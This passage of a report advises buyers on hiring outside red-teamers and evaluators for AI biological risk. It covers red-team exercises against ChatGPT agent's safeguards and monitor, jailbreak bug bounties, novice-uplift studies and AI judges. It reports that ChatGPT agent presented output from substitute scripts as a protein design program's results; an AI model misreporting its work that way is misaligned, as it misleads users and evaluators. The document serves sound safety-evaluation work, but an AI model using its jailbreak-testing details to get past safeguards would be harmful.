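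The AI Office is working on a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the Office presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. In November it invited ideas for a further workshop, on embedded evaluators. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises the possibility of public grades, which a regulator such as the AI Office might award.

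The main objection is that nobody yet knows what to accredit. Examiners of electricians can rely on decades of evidence about which mistakes cause fires, but there is no comparable evidence that a doctorate, three years' work or a published method makes someone better at finding dangerous behaviour in a model. The job also keeps changing. A standard written in 2024 would have favoured people who were good at jailbreaking chatbots, just before much of the work moved to agents. The AI Office says its current views may change as the field develops. A statement by the Code's drafters, republished by the Future of Life Institute, calls for regular reviews, for example every two years.

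Early standards also tend to suit incumbents. The AI Office chose its workshop participants for their experience in evaluating models or their influence on policy. This is a sensible way to find people who know the subject, but some of them probably work for organisations that the AI Office will later score. Those participants have no obvious reason to press for a rule that would help the competition winner. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than the public.

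These objections apply much more strongly to accrediting attack skill than to accrediting basic qualifications. An official body could already check identities, degrees, conflicts of interest and information security, since none of those depends on the latest kind of attack. Accrediting attack skill would require a practical test on a current model, and the pass would need to expire after perhaps a year.

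A regulator would have better access to confidential work than any private buyer. Signatories must send the AI Office their model reports, including any outside evaluators' reports that confidentiality terms allow them to share. The AI Office could therefore compare what different testers found in similar models, and it has asked for advice on how to take non-public work into account. Doing this well would mean reading many long technical reports. If it doesn't have the staff for that, it will have to judge testers by their paperwork, which would not screen out the labelling contractor.

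## OpenAI's ChatGPT agent tests with biologists and attack specialists

Until a regulator compares testers' reports, buyers have to rely on what AI developers publish, mostly in system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is one of the more useful ones because several very different groups tested the same product for biological misuse. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user.

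OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as though it could. It trained the model to refuse all help with biological weapons and to give only general answers about research that could serve either medicine or weapons. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology, and a second AI model, the monitor, checked them for dangerous material. OpenAI also banned users who sought such material. To get a dangerous answer, an attacker had to get past several safeguards at once.

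### Who tested the product

Some groups attacked the product with its safeguards on. Others used a "helpful-only" version, from which OpenAI had removed some of the guardrails, to find out what the model could do when it didn't refuse.

| Testers | Stated qualifications | Access | Time | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network | Biosafety-relevant PhD and earlier biosafety red teaming | Pre-release product with early safeguards | Not given | Score as high as possible on a biological risk scoring guide | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
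| FAR.AI | None for individuals | Not given | 40 hours over two weeks | Get past the biological safeguards | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AI Security Institute | Attack and biosecurity specialists, according to a later account | Prototypes, the monitor's reasoning, internal policy | Four rounds | Attack the safeguards, using OpenAI's queries | Seven universal attacks |
| CAISI (US government) | None for this test | Prototypes | Not given | Attack the safeguards, using OpenAI's queries | No separate result |
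| Two SecureBio virologists | PhDs, with 6 and 10 years' laboratory work on dangerous human viruses | Helpful-only version | About 10 hours | Explore what the model knew and would share | Better sources than earlier models, and a clearer path to potential harm |
| Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | Relevant professional and academic backgrounds | Helpful-only version | 3 to 5 hours each | Try dangerous tasks and rate the model | Average success of about 7.7 out of 10 |
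| Contractors playing novices | Science or technology background outside biology | Pre-release product | A day's practice, then two one-hour quizzes | Answer questions with and without the agent | No large benefit |

The 16 biologists made 179 submissions to OpenAI. They believed 110 were unsafe and thought the other 69 were safe but worth a second look, including 25 in which the model had been needlessly cautious. OpenAI found that 16 of the submissions exceeded its threshold. It resolved each of these either by changing the product or by deciding on review that the material was allowed. It doesn't say how many fell into each group, so the number of real failures may be well below 16.

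At least 94 of the 110 submissions that a biologist considered unsafe therefore fell below the threshold. Most of those answers may have been dangerous but incomplete, the biologists, whose job was to find problems, may have reported anything doubtful, or OpenAI may have set the threshold too high. OpenAI acknowledges that its policy may sometimes conflict with expert assessments, because experts don't fully agree about research with both good and bad uses. A buyer can't settle that disagreement before work starts, but can agree on a threshold with the testers and later ask to see the submissions that fell below it.

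### Sixteen, seven and three

The three groups' results count different things, so they don't rank the biologists first and FAR.AI last. A biologist's submission contained one or more conversations that, taken together, seemed unsafe. Each of the UK institute's attacks was universal, meaning it worked across many requests. Each vulnerability FAR.AI found beat some of the system's layers, but none beat the whole system on its own.

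If one technique got dangerous answers to 40 questions, the institute would report one attack, but a biologist who used it could file 40 submissions. OpenAI doesn't say how many techniques or people produced the 16 high-scoring submissions, so they could all have come from one person using one technique.

The groups also had very different access. The UK institute could read the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy on biology, neither of which is public. It began by testing o3, an earlier model with earlier safeguards, and went through four rounds of attacks and patches. Its seven attacks worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched them all. FAR.AI had 40 hours. OpenAI doesn't say which patches were in place when each group started, and a group that starts after a round of patching tests a system that is harder to break.

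Whatever their qualifications, testers will also find more if they can fail repeatedly without losing their accounts. For two days, OpenAI ran the red teamers' traffic through its normal enforcement process, and its staff banned every tester who was active. The UK institute worked with the banning system switched off.

### What each skill contributed

The clearest evidence that domain knowledge matters comes from the tests that didn't require anyone to bypass the model's safeguards. The seven biosafety experts rated the model close to a specialist on questions of fact and laboratory method, but they spotted wrong details that could have wasted months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. A tester who had never worked in a laboratory would probably have recorded those answers as fully dangerous.

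SecureBio similarly found that when ChatGPT agent couldn't install a protein design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results. Anyone who read only the final answer could have counted that as a success. SecureBio also noticed that the product had apparently changed partway through testing. It began answering after a single short burst of reasoning, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. A less careful tester might have concluded that the model was bad at biology.

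OpenAI later used some of the most challenging prompts from the 16 biologists to test the model's refusals without the other safeguards. The model gave an unsafe response to 12.1% of them, compared with 3.1% for a set of risky prompts resembling those from ordinary users. OpenAI selected both sets for difficulty, so the gap partly reflects how it chose them, but it also fits with biologists knowing what to ask for.

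These tests don't show how biologists without attack experience would have done against the full safeguards, because all 16 testers had taken part in earlier biosafety red teaming and so had at least some skill in both biology and attacks. OpenAI also had experienced red teamers with no background in biosafety, who would have made a good comparison group, but it used them to try out the design of the novice study and doesn't report their results separately.

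OpenAI describes the biologists' campaign as a search for universal jailbreaks and reports none from it. This may be because of the instructions rather than the biologists' ability. OpenAI told them to score as high as they could on one scoring guide of their choice, and a person with a high score on one guide has little reason to check whether the same technique works on the others.

In these tests, domain experts could judge whether an answer would help, and people with attack skill found weaknesses that applied to many questions. But OpenAI's figures can't show how much worse either group would have done without the other's knowledge.

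The contractors had a different job, which was to show what a novice could achieve, so a vendor recruited them mainly for their lack of biology knowledge. On a quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, people scored 50.5% on average with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On a quiz about anthrax, they scored 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large benefit, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, so it could have missed a smaller one. Generalists were the right people to take these quizzes but not necessarily to mark them, and OpenAI doesn't say who did the marking.

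### The UK institute's mixed team

Two months later, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) described the British tests more fully. The UK institute's team combined specialists in attacking AI with specialists in biosecurity. The team began work in May 2025, continued through the release of GPT-5 in August, and met OpenAI's staff about once a week.

OpenAI gave the team prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal guidance on biological misuse and the monitor's written reasoning. It also switched off individual protections so the team could test the others separately, and built special configurations when the team's results suggested something new to investigate. The team used manual and automated attacks.

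The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, covering GPT-5 as well as ChatGPT agent. OpenAI fixed some of the problems in the product and others in its policy enforcement, and it retrained some of its filters. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, a universal attack on the full system required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings during development, so an ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing it.

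This is OpenAI's description of a partnership it was pleased with. It omits the team's size, the members' qualifications and who found what, which are the details a buyer would most like to know. It's also hard to tell how much of the team's results came from skill and how much from special access. OpenAI says the access made the testing more efficient and helped to expose failures that outsiders would struggle to find. A buyer who hires a similar team but gives it only the public product shouldn't expect similar results.

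A cybersecurity test provides better evidence for mixing skills. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT agent's security with a team that knew both conventional cybersecurity and AI agents. The team found two new flaws and at first thought neither was useful to an attacker. Further analysis showed that the team could exploit them by adding a weakness specific to AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

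A tester with only conventional security skills might well have stopped at the first conclusion and reported the two bugs as harmless. This is a single case, and some members of CAISI's team may have had both skills, but we can see here what the second skill added.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

After releasing a product, OpenAI also pays outsiders who can defeat its biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited people to attack ChatGPT agent, and its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a similar ten-level challenge that September. The next call, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026. The heise online article *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* describes the experience that call accepted.

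| | July 2025 (ChatGPT agent) | April 2026 (GPT-5.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Experience accepted | AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk | AI red teaming, security or biosafety |
| Challenge | One jailbreak that gets answers to ten biology and chemistry questions | One jailbreak that gets answers to five biology questions without setting off moderation |
| Vetting | Invitations to a vetted list, plus reviewed applications | Invitations to a vetted list, plus reviewed applications |
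| Top prize | $25,000 | $25,000, later raised to $50,000 |
| Other prizes | $10,000 for the first team to answer all ten with several jailbreaks; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion | Smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| Outcome given in OpenAI's July 2026 update | None | None |

The "or" in the first row lets in security researchers with no biology training and microbiologists who have never attacked a model. This is sensible because OpenAI supplies the questions, so entrants don't need to know which knowledge is dangerous. But a win would be strong evidence of attack skill and almost no evidence of domain knowledge.

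In 2025, applicants gave their name, affiliation and a brief track record, and wrote a 150-word plan. Asking for a short plan is an easy way to find out whether someone has thought about the problem, and other buyers could do the same. But the 2025 call was open for only 12 days, compared with two months in 2026. OpenAI hasn't explained in these calls how it weighs a contest record against a doctorate, or how people get onto the vetted list of "trusted bio red-teamers", so buyers can't tell from an acceptance what OpenAI liked about the applicant.

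On July 9, 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top prize. It didn't say whether anyone had won under the earlier calls. OpenAI might have raised the prize because nobody had, or because it thought such jailbreaks had become harder to find or more important to learn about.

Participants can't easily help buyers, because the confidentiality agreement covers their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI. Anthropic's early tests of its classifiers were much more informative, because its researchers published how many people took part and how far the best of them got.

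### What the 2026 system cards disclose

OpenAI has more recently reported much larger testing efforts, but often with less detail about the people involved. In the system card for GPT-5.6, it credits "expert humans and external testers" with looking for gaps in the safeguards. It also reports using more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's three human campaigns to test its biological safeguards in 2025 took over 5,000 hours in total. Computing hours and human hours aren't equivalent, but the difference suggests how much of the search for jailbreaks is now automated.

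OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly identifies people by their organisations. It describes the cybersecurity testing firm Irregular and its tests, but not the staff who ran them. Irregular tested the model's ability to carry out attacks. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

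That omission isn't very serious for the 86 successes, because Irregular is reporting the flaws it found to the makers of the affected products, who can check them. The 140 failures are harder to interpret without knowing who the testers were. These tests measured the model's abilities, so they don't show whether its safeguards would stop a criminal. On safeguards, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and refers to further "internal and external red-teaming".

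In biology, OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders, including virologists and synthetic biologists. They helped decide which threats to worry about and how to measure them. That work is valuable, but a founder's attendance at the workshop doesn't mean the founder's company tested GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes its descriptions of several new biology tests. Seven academics supplied 21 unpublished experimental results so OpenAI could test whether the model would predict them, and Sequitur Research tested how much simulated laboratory work the model could do alone. Outsiders in these tests supplied data or designed a measurement, and the phrase "external experts contributed" would be accurate for either role.

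SecureBio tested the same model's safeguards before release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model should refuse to help someone evade the safety checks on synthetic DNA orders. The model refused every request with all its safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with OpenAI's biology filters switched off, whereas earlier models had refused them all. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without the filters.

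If OpenAI had offered only the finished product, SecureBio would have seen perfect scores and missed the problem. The quality of the finding depended at least as much on access as on the testers' doctorates. SecureBio had 15 business days between getting access on October 26 and delivering its final report on November 13, five fewer than the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. For GPT-5.5, it had access for just over a week.

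In 2025, OpenAI gave the degrees and years of laboratory work of the two virologists who tested ChatGPT agent. SecureBio describes the people who later did the manual tests of GPT-6.2 Astra as "our team's virology experts". A buyer can't assume that these are the same two people, and would have to ask SecureBio who they are and which viruses they had handled.

SecureBio's willingness to publish unfavorable results is a better sign than a job title. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused over 90%. SecureBio published that figure while thanking OpenAI for access and hoping to do more such work. A buyer comparing vendors could ask each for the least flattering report it has published about a company it still works with.

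## The Scale AI and SecureBio study of novices doing biology tasks with AI

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments did far better on hard biology problems when they could use AI models, and sometimes better than specialists working without them. "In silico" means on a computer. Scale AI and SecureBio gave their novices up to 13 hours, while the contractors who played novices in OpenAI's tests had an hour for each quiz. A vendor with a large generalist workforce could cite the study as proof that it doesn't need biologists, so a buyer should know what the participants did.

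### The novices and their tasks

Ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding tasks, usually one each. The study counted them as biology novices based on what they said about themselves. At least one may not have been a novice, because someone working without AI mentioned "past wet lab work" (hands-on laboratory experience) in a note.

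The ten alternated between working with AI models and working without them, while the 47 each worked under only one of these conditions. People in the AI condition could switch between o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and other models from mid-2025. People in the condition without AI could search the internet but had to avoid any AI, including the summaries in Google's search results.

| Task set | What participants had to do | Time limit per task | Tasks |
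|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Work through a multi-step virus design problem | 13 hours | 1 |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Write code, for example to run a laboratory robot | 5 hours | 3 |
| World Class Biology | Answer advanced research questions in writing | 6 hours | 20 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Find out why a virology experiment failed | 1.5 hours | 60 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Solve practical problems in work with human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 40 |
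| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Solve problems with routine laboratory methods | 1.5 hours | 40 |
| LAB-Bench | Interpret figures, protocols and DNA sequences | 1.5 hours | 28 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer very hard academic questions | 4 hours | 18 |

Novices with models did better than the controls on seven of the eight sets. Zhang and colleagues put the overall advantage at 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), which seems to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. This is a large effect, but novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

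The exception was Long-Form Virology, where the controls scored 58.2% and the novices with models scored 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone received the key research paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues think the models had less to add as a result. If they are right, much of the benefit on the other tasks may have come from finding the right source quickly.

Four of the task sets also had scores from experts, who could use any resource except AI and help from colleagues. Novices with models outscored the experts on three, including the virology test (27.7% versus 22.2%) and the human pathogen test (41.3% versus 31.0%). The experts scored higher on molecular biology (32.5% versus 25.3%).

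I would not build a hiring policy on those wins.

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to 90. The novices' scores on these tests came from only ten people, about two per question, so a lead of five or ten points over the experts could be luck, though their lead over the controls is much too big to be luck.

### Models did better without the novices

On most of the sets, the best model alone scored higher than the novices using models. In molecular biology, the model scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%, so a novice could have roughly doubled their score by copying that model's answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

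Novices most clearly improved on what the models could do alone in Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But this is one of the less trustworthy results, because a few participants had found some of the test's questions posted in full online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data for it early.

About 83% of the novices who used models described verifying an answer at least once, and about half were unsure which of several models to believe. Even so, when they said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for controls who were equally sure. The models improved people's judgement of their own answers, but not nearly enough for a buyer to rely on that judgement.

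### Novices as stand-ins for attackers

The study does support hiring novices to play unskilled attackers, since a company has to watch ordinary people use its model to learn how far they could get. A virologist is badly suited to that role because they can't forget what they know. They will automatically ask the right follow-up question, or mentally correct a wrong temperature and credit the model with a working procedure.

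Tests with novices can also show whether safeguards stop them. Zhang and colleagues say that 89.6% of participants with models reported little difficulty in getting risky information despite the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 89.6% are the participants in whose notes an AI model found no complaints about safety filters. The same method found "LLM refusal" in the notes of 22.1% of the controls, who had no model, so either the AI made mistakes or the label covers something else.

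Many of the questions also gave models little reason to refuse. The virology test, for example, leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Some models did refuse more sensitive questions, and SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the human pathogen test. Novices who met a refusal could try another company's model, as a real attacker could. A repeat of the study today might produce a different figure, because safeguards have changed since mid-2025. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of its biology tests.

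A buyer who wants novices should check that they lack the relevant knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' participants ranged from science students to "expert red teamers", and some had worked on testing models or writing prompts. People with that experience may be novices in biology, but they aren't ordinary users at getting past a refusal. The buyer should also consider motivation, because most of those who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers, whereas someone who wants to cause harm may keep going for months.

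### With an answer key and without one

The novices did not need to judge whether answers were right, because specialists had written the questions and answers in advance. A program could therefore mark most of the tests by comparing the letters in a novice's answer with those in the specialists' answer. Free-form answers can also be marked against material that experts have written. For Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three AI models marked answers to World Class Biology against experts' explanations and marking guides.

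A red teamer usually has no answer key and has to judge whether a confidently written procedure would work. To see how this affects a report, suppose a tester collects 100 detailed answers, of which 30 would work and 70 contain a mistake that would ruin the experiment. A novice calls 90% of the working answers dangerous, but also 70% of the flawed ones, because they read just as well. A specialist also calls 90% of the working answers dangerous, but only 10% of the flawed ones. The company then retrains the model, and only 10 of the next 100 answers would work.

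| | Answers that would work | Novice's count | Specialist's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 30 | 76 | 34 |
| After retraining | 10 | 72 | 18 |

The number of working answers has fallen by two-thirds, but the novice's count has hardly changed, so the company may conclude that the retraining failed. With a key, the novice would have reported 30 and then 10. These rates are invented, and a real novice might do better or worse. The opposite error, dismissing a reply that contains the missing step, could be more serious in a high-severity domain.

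An answer key also covers only questions that somebody has already thought to ask. The participants received a description of a failed experiment and a list of possible explanations, and about 80% of those with models asked for a direct answer at some point, for instance by pasting in the question. Without that information, few would have known that the experiment could fail in that way. SecureBio has replied to a similar objection that tutorials and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck. That may be true of someone with months for one project, but a tester with a two-week contract has to know where to look.

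So a buyer could give novices a list of requests written by specialists, see how many they can get the AI to answer, and have a specialist grade the answers. The study doesn't support asking the novices to write the list or do the grading.

### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether similar models helped people do biology rather than answer questions about it. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. From June to August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory, working alone and without instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI.

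The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing virus particles and measuring RNA. The middle three are the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without models (6.6%).

The models may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. In an analysis designed afterwards that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing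 the core tasks. It is therefore poor evidence that models make no difference.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers, or to know what to ask next. The DNA task results fit this explanation. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

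The trial couldn't test the suggestion directly, because it had no specialists using the same models, and there are other explanations. Two in five people with models never uploaded a photograph, so they may not have got the best out of them. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because someone learning to keep cells free of contamination would rather watch it done.

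The laboratory also gave participants feedback. They could try each task as often as they liked, and when they submitted DNA for sequencing, they got the results within a day. A novice who followed bad advice therefore had a good chance of finding out, unlike a novice who only reads the same advice in a chat window and rates it "dangerous".

Together, the two studies should make a buyer careful about how a vendor words its findings. A vendor can reasonably claim that novices scored higher on a virology test with a model, but to claim that a novice could make a virus with it, the vendor needs laboratory tests or at least the judgment of someone who has worked in a laboratory.

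### How the Virology Capabilities Test works

Most of the claims that AI now beats virologists rest on the virology test in Zhang and colleagues' study. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how SecureBio built the test. Virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average, contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image.

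SecureBio then gave 36 expert virologists questions in the areas where they said they were most competent. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the virologists had not written or reviewed the questions they answered. They averaged about 22%. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had been given.

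Models have improved since. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, above every expert who had taken the test, and later that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 55.8% for GPT-6 Astra, or 63.1% if its refusals count as correct answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, a score of 56.4% on the 107 text-only questions in a July 2026 version of the test, compared with 21.1% for the experts.

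The models' lead is real, but the experts knew a good deal more of the material than their score of 22% suggests, because the marking is strict. Each question has four to ten statements, and a person gets credit only for picking every true one and no false ones. Suppose a question has six statements and an expert has a 78% chance of judging each correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting all six right is 0.78^6, or about 23%. By the same calculation, a score of 56% corresponds to about 91% on each statement.

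Each answer in the key is also only a consensus among a few virologists. SecureBio noticed a few answers that AI models consistently disagreed with, and some of those may be wrong.

### What a doctorate still proves

These results weaken one common reason for hiring someone with a doctorate, the expectation that they will know the answer. On a practical question in their declared speciality, a single virologist often doesn't give the answer a few colleagues would agree on, and a good model now gives it more often. Some of the virologists may have overstated their specialities, as job applicants do, but whether or not they did, a buyer shouldn't assume that one biologist's answers are correct.

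The advantage of models is less clear when tests aren't multiple choice. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 108 laboratory protocols with serious errors and asked it to explain how to fix them. It scored 41.4%, well below the 54% needed to place in the top fifth of 19 scientists with PhDs. On another open-ended test, which used unpublished protocols, the model scored 48.4%, above the 36.4% needed to place in the top fifth of 12 scientists. OpenAI thinks the second test may be getting too easy for models, so models may soon close the gap on the first.

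The virology test also leaves out most of the lab work that happens between the problems it asks about. It doesn't require anyone to keep cells alive for three weeks, notice that a culture looks slightly wrong before anything has failed, or decide which of five problems to deal with first. A doctorate based on laboratory work is decent evidence of these abilities, though not proof. SecureBio also left out a small amount of material it considered too hazardous, which may be what an AI lab worried about a biological attack cares about most.

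SecureBio's manual testing of GPT-5.5 shows what experienced biologists can contribute even when the model outscores them. Three biologists with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours questioning it. They asked it to plan experiments following up on published work, and recognized that one plan largely matched a completed but not yet published study. The model also misread a paper and defended its reading until they pointed out the mistake, which a novice could have missed.

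SecureBio employs biologists, so it has some interest in finding them useful, but both observations depended on knowledge that the testers had and most other users of the model would lack. A buyer interviewing a biologist could ask what they have learned from their own lab work that has never been published, including from failed experiments, and how they would use it to test a model.

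## Chemistry and biology experts grading dangerous answers

Laboratory experience also helps a tester grade answers, as a harmless example from baking shows. Suppose a chatbot writes a polished bread recipe that says to stir the yeast into boiling water. Someone who has never baked would see nothing wrong, but the water would kill the yeast and the bread would not rise. Now suppose someone else asks why their dough stays flat, and the chatbot replies only that their water is too hot. The reply looks trivial, but it gives the baker the one fact they were missing.

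If the subject were a weapon, a tester who didn't know the field would report the recipe as dangerous and ignore the one-line reply. The company may respond to the false alarm by tightening safeguards that were working, which would block legitimate chemists. It may also release a model that gives an attacker the one piece of information they lack, because the tester missed the dangerous answer.

### Three experts and an AI judge

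Several of the studies described so far left most of the grading to an AI judge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked such a judge against human experts. The study compared how much dangerous chemical and biological help 12 commercial models give, using GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, as the judge. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently graded 50 conversations and 50 answers without seeing the models' names or the judge's scores.

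In each conversation, an automated attacker had pressed a model for dangerous help over five rounds, and a high score meant the model had resisted. The 50 answers came from models that had complied with a request, and a higher score meant the answer would be more useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. Both scales ran from 0 to 100.

| | 50 conversations (high = safer) | 50 answers (high = more harmful) |
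|---|---|---|
| Experts' agreement on scores (intraclass correlation) | 0.912 | 0.853 |
| Experts' agreement on verdicts (kappa) | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Each expert's average score | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| AI judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Rank correlation between judge and experts | 0.777 | 0.627 |
| Judge's average minus experts' average | +23.8 | +18.4 |

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from who grades them or chance. For the answers, it was about 85%. Kappa measures how often graders reach the same verdict (here safe, borderline or unsafe) after correcting for chance, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two experts agree on 40% of the items, a kappa of 0.71 means they agreed on about 83%. Experts can give an answer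 similar scores but different verdicts, because scores such as 59 and 61 may fall on opposite sides of a cutoff between verdicts.

The three psychiatrists who graded chatbot answers for Jafari and colleagues agreed far less, with an agreement score of 0.295 at best. This is probably because whether a procedure is complete is mostly a question of fact, while clinicians can reasonably differ about how to talk to a suicidal person. Graders also agree more easily on a batch that ranges from harmless to alarming than on one where every item is borderline.

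Agreement doesn't prove that the experts were right. They may share a mistaken belief, and for obvious reasons nobody tried the procedures.

### Where the AI judge went wrong

The judge ranked the items in roughly the same order as the experts did, but its scores were much too high. A high score means opposite things on the two scales, so the judge made both of the errors in the baking example.

The judge was too lenient on the models in the conversations. It typically rated conversations that most of the experts considered unsafe 46 points safer than the experts did, compared with 3.5 points for those that most considered safe. With the answers, the judge raised false alarms. It typically rated answers that the experts considered safe about 32 points more dangerous than the experts did, compared with about 2 points for the unsafe ones.

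The gap varied too much for a company to correct it by subtracting 18 points from every answer's score. For most answers, the score was between 14 points below the experts' score and 50 points above it.

Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and use the judge only to rank models. Even so, small scoring errors could change the ranking, because the average harmfulness of the 12 models' answers differed by only 8.6 points. The judge also scored answers from OpenAI's own GPT models 7.9 points higher than five other AI judges did on average, while it scored answers from other companies' models 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. A buyer whose vendor uses a single AI judge should ask which model it is and whether it comes from the same company as the model under test.

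### One expert or several

One expert is probably enough to rank answers by danger. By the standard formula, averaging three experts' scores would raise the reliability of answer scores from 0.85 to about 0.95, a fairly small gain for three times the cost.

One expert is not enough to decide whether an answer is too dangerous. One of the three consistently gave lower scores, about 11 points below the other two on the conversations and 7 to 10 points below on the answers. A buyer who had hired only that expert would have been told that the models resisted pressure less well, and gave less dangerous answers, than the other two experts believed. If the company's threshold for action were 40 points, two experts' scores would put the average answer above it and the third's would put it below.

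The experts also disagreed about novelty, meaning how far an answer went beyond what is already public. Two experts' scores averaged about 4 out of 25, and the third's averaged 9.8. This matters because a company may reasonably worry less about an answer that anyone could find in a library. A buyer could ask experts to name the public source when they give an answer a low novelty score.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough arrangement. Amazon and a company called Nemesys Insights had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary attacks, some with an AI model's help, and 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had involved AI. Two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism or organised crime graded each plan. If two scores differed by at least 3 points on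 an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert joined the grading.

The technical experts needed a doctorate in the field or substantial progress towards one, direct expertise in such weapons, or, for radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a reactor. The other specialists mattered because the model often helped with science and practicalities to different degrees. For chemical attacks, Gupta and colleagues detected no scientific benefit from the model, but its practical help with revising a plan came close to their threshold, which a chemist grading alone could have missed.

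Most buyers can't afford four experts per answer. A cheaper option is to have one expert grade every answer, a second grade those that would affect the decision to release, and a third grade only those on which the first two disagree.

### Chemists who checked an AI grader's reasoning

Experts can also check how an AI grader reaches its scores. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which chemists from the data-labelling company Surge AI read 120 pairs of answers to four chemical weapons tasks. For each pair, they decided which answer would be more useful to a novice before they saw the reasoning of an AI grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had compared the same two answers.

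| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with the chemists |
|---|---|
| AI grader comparing the two answers | 88% |
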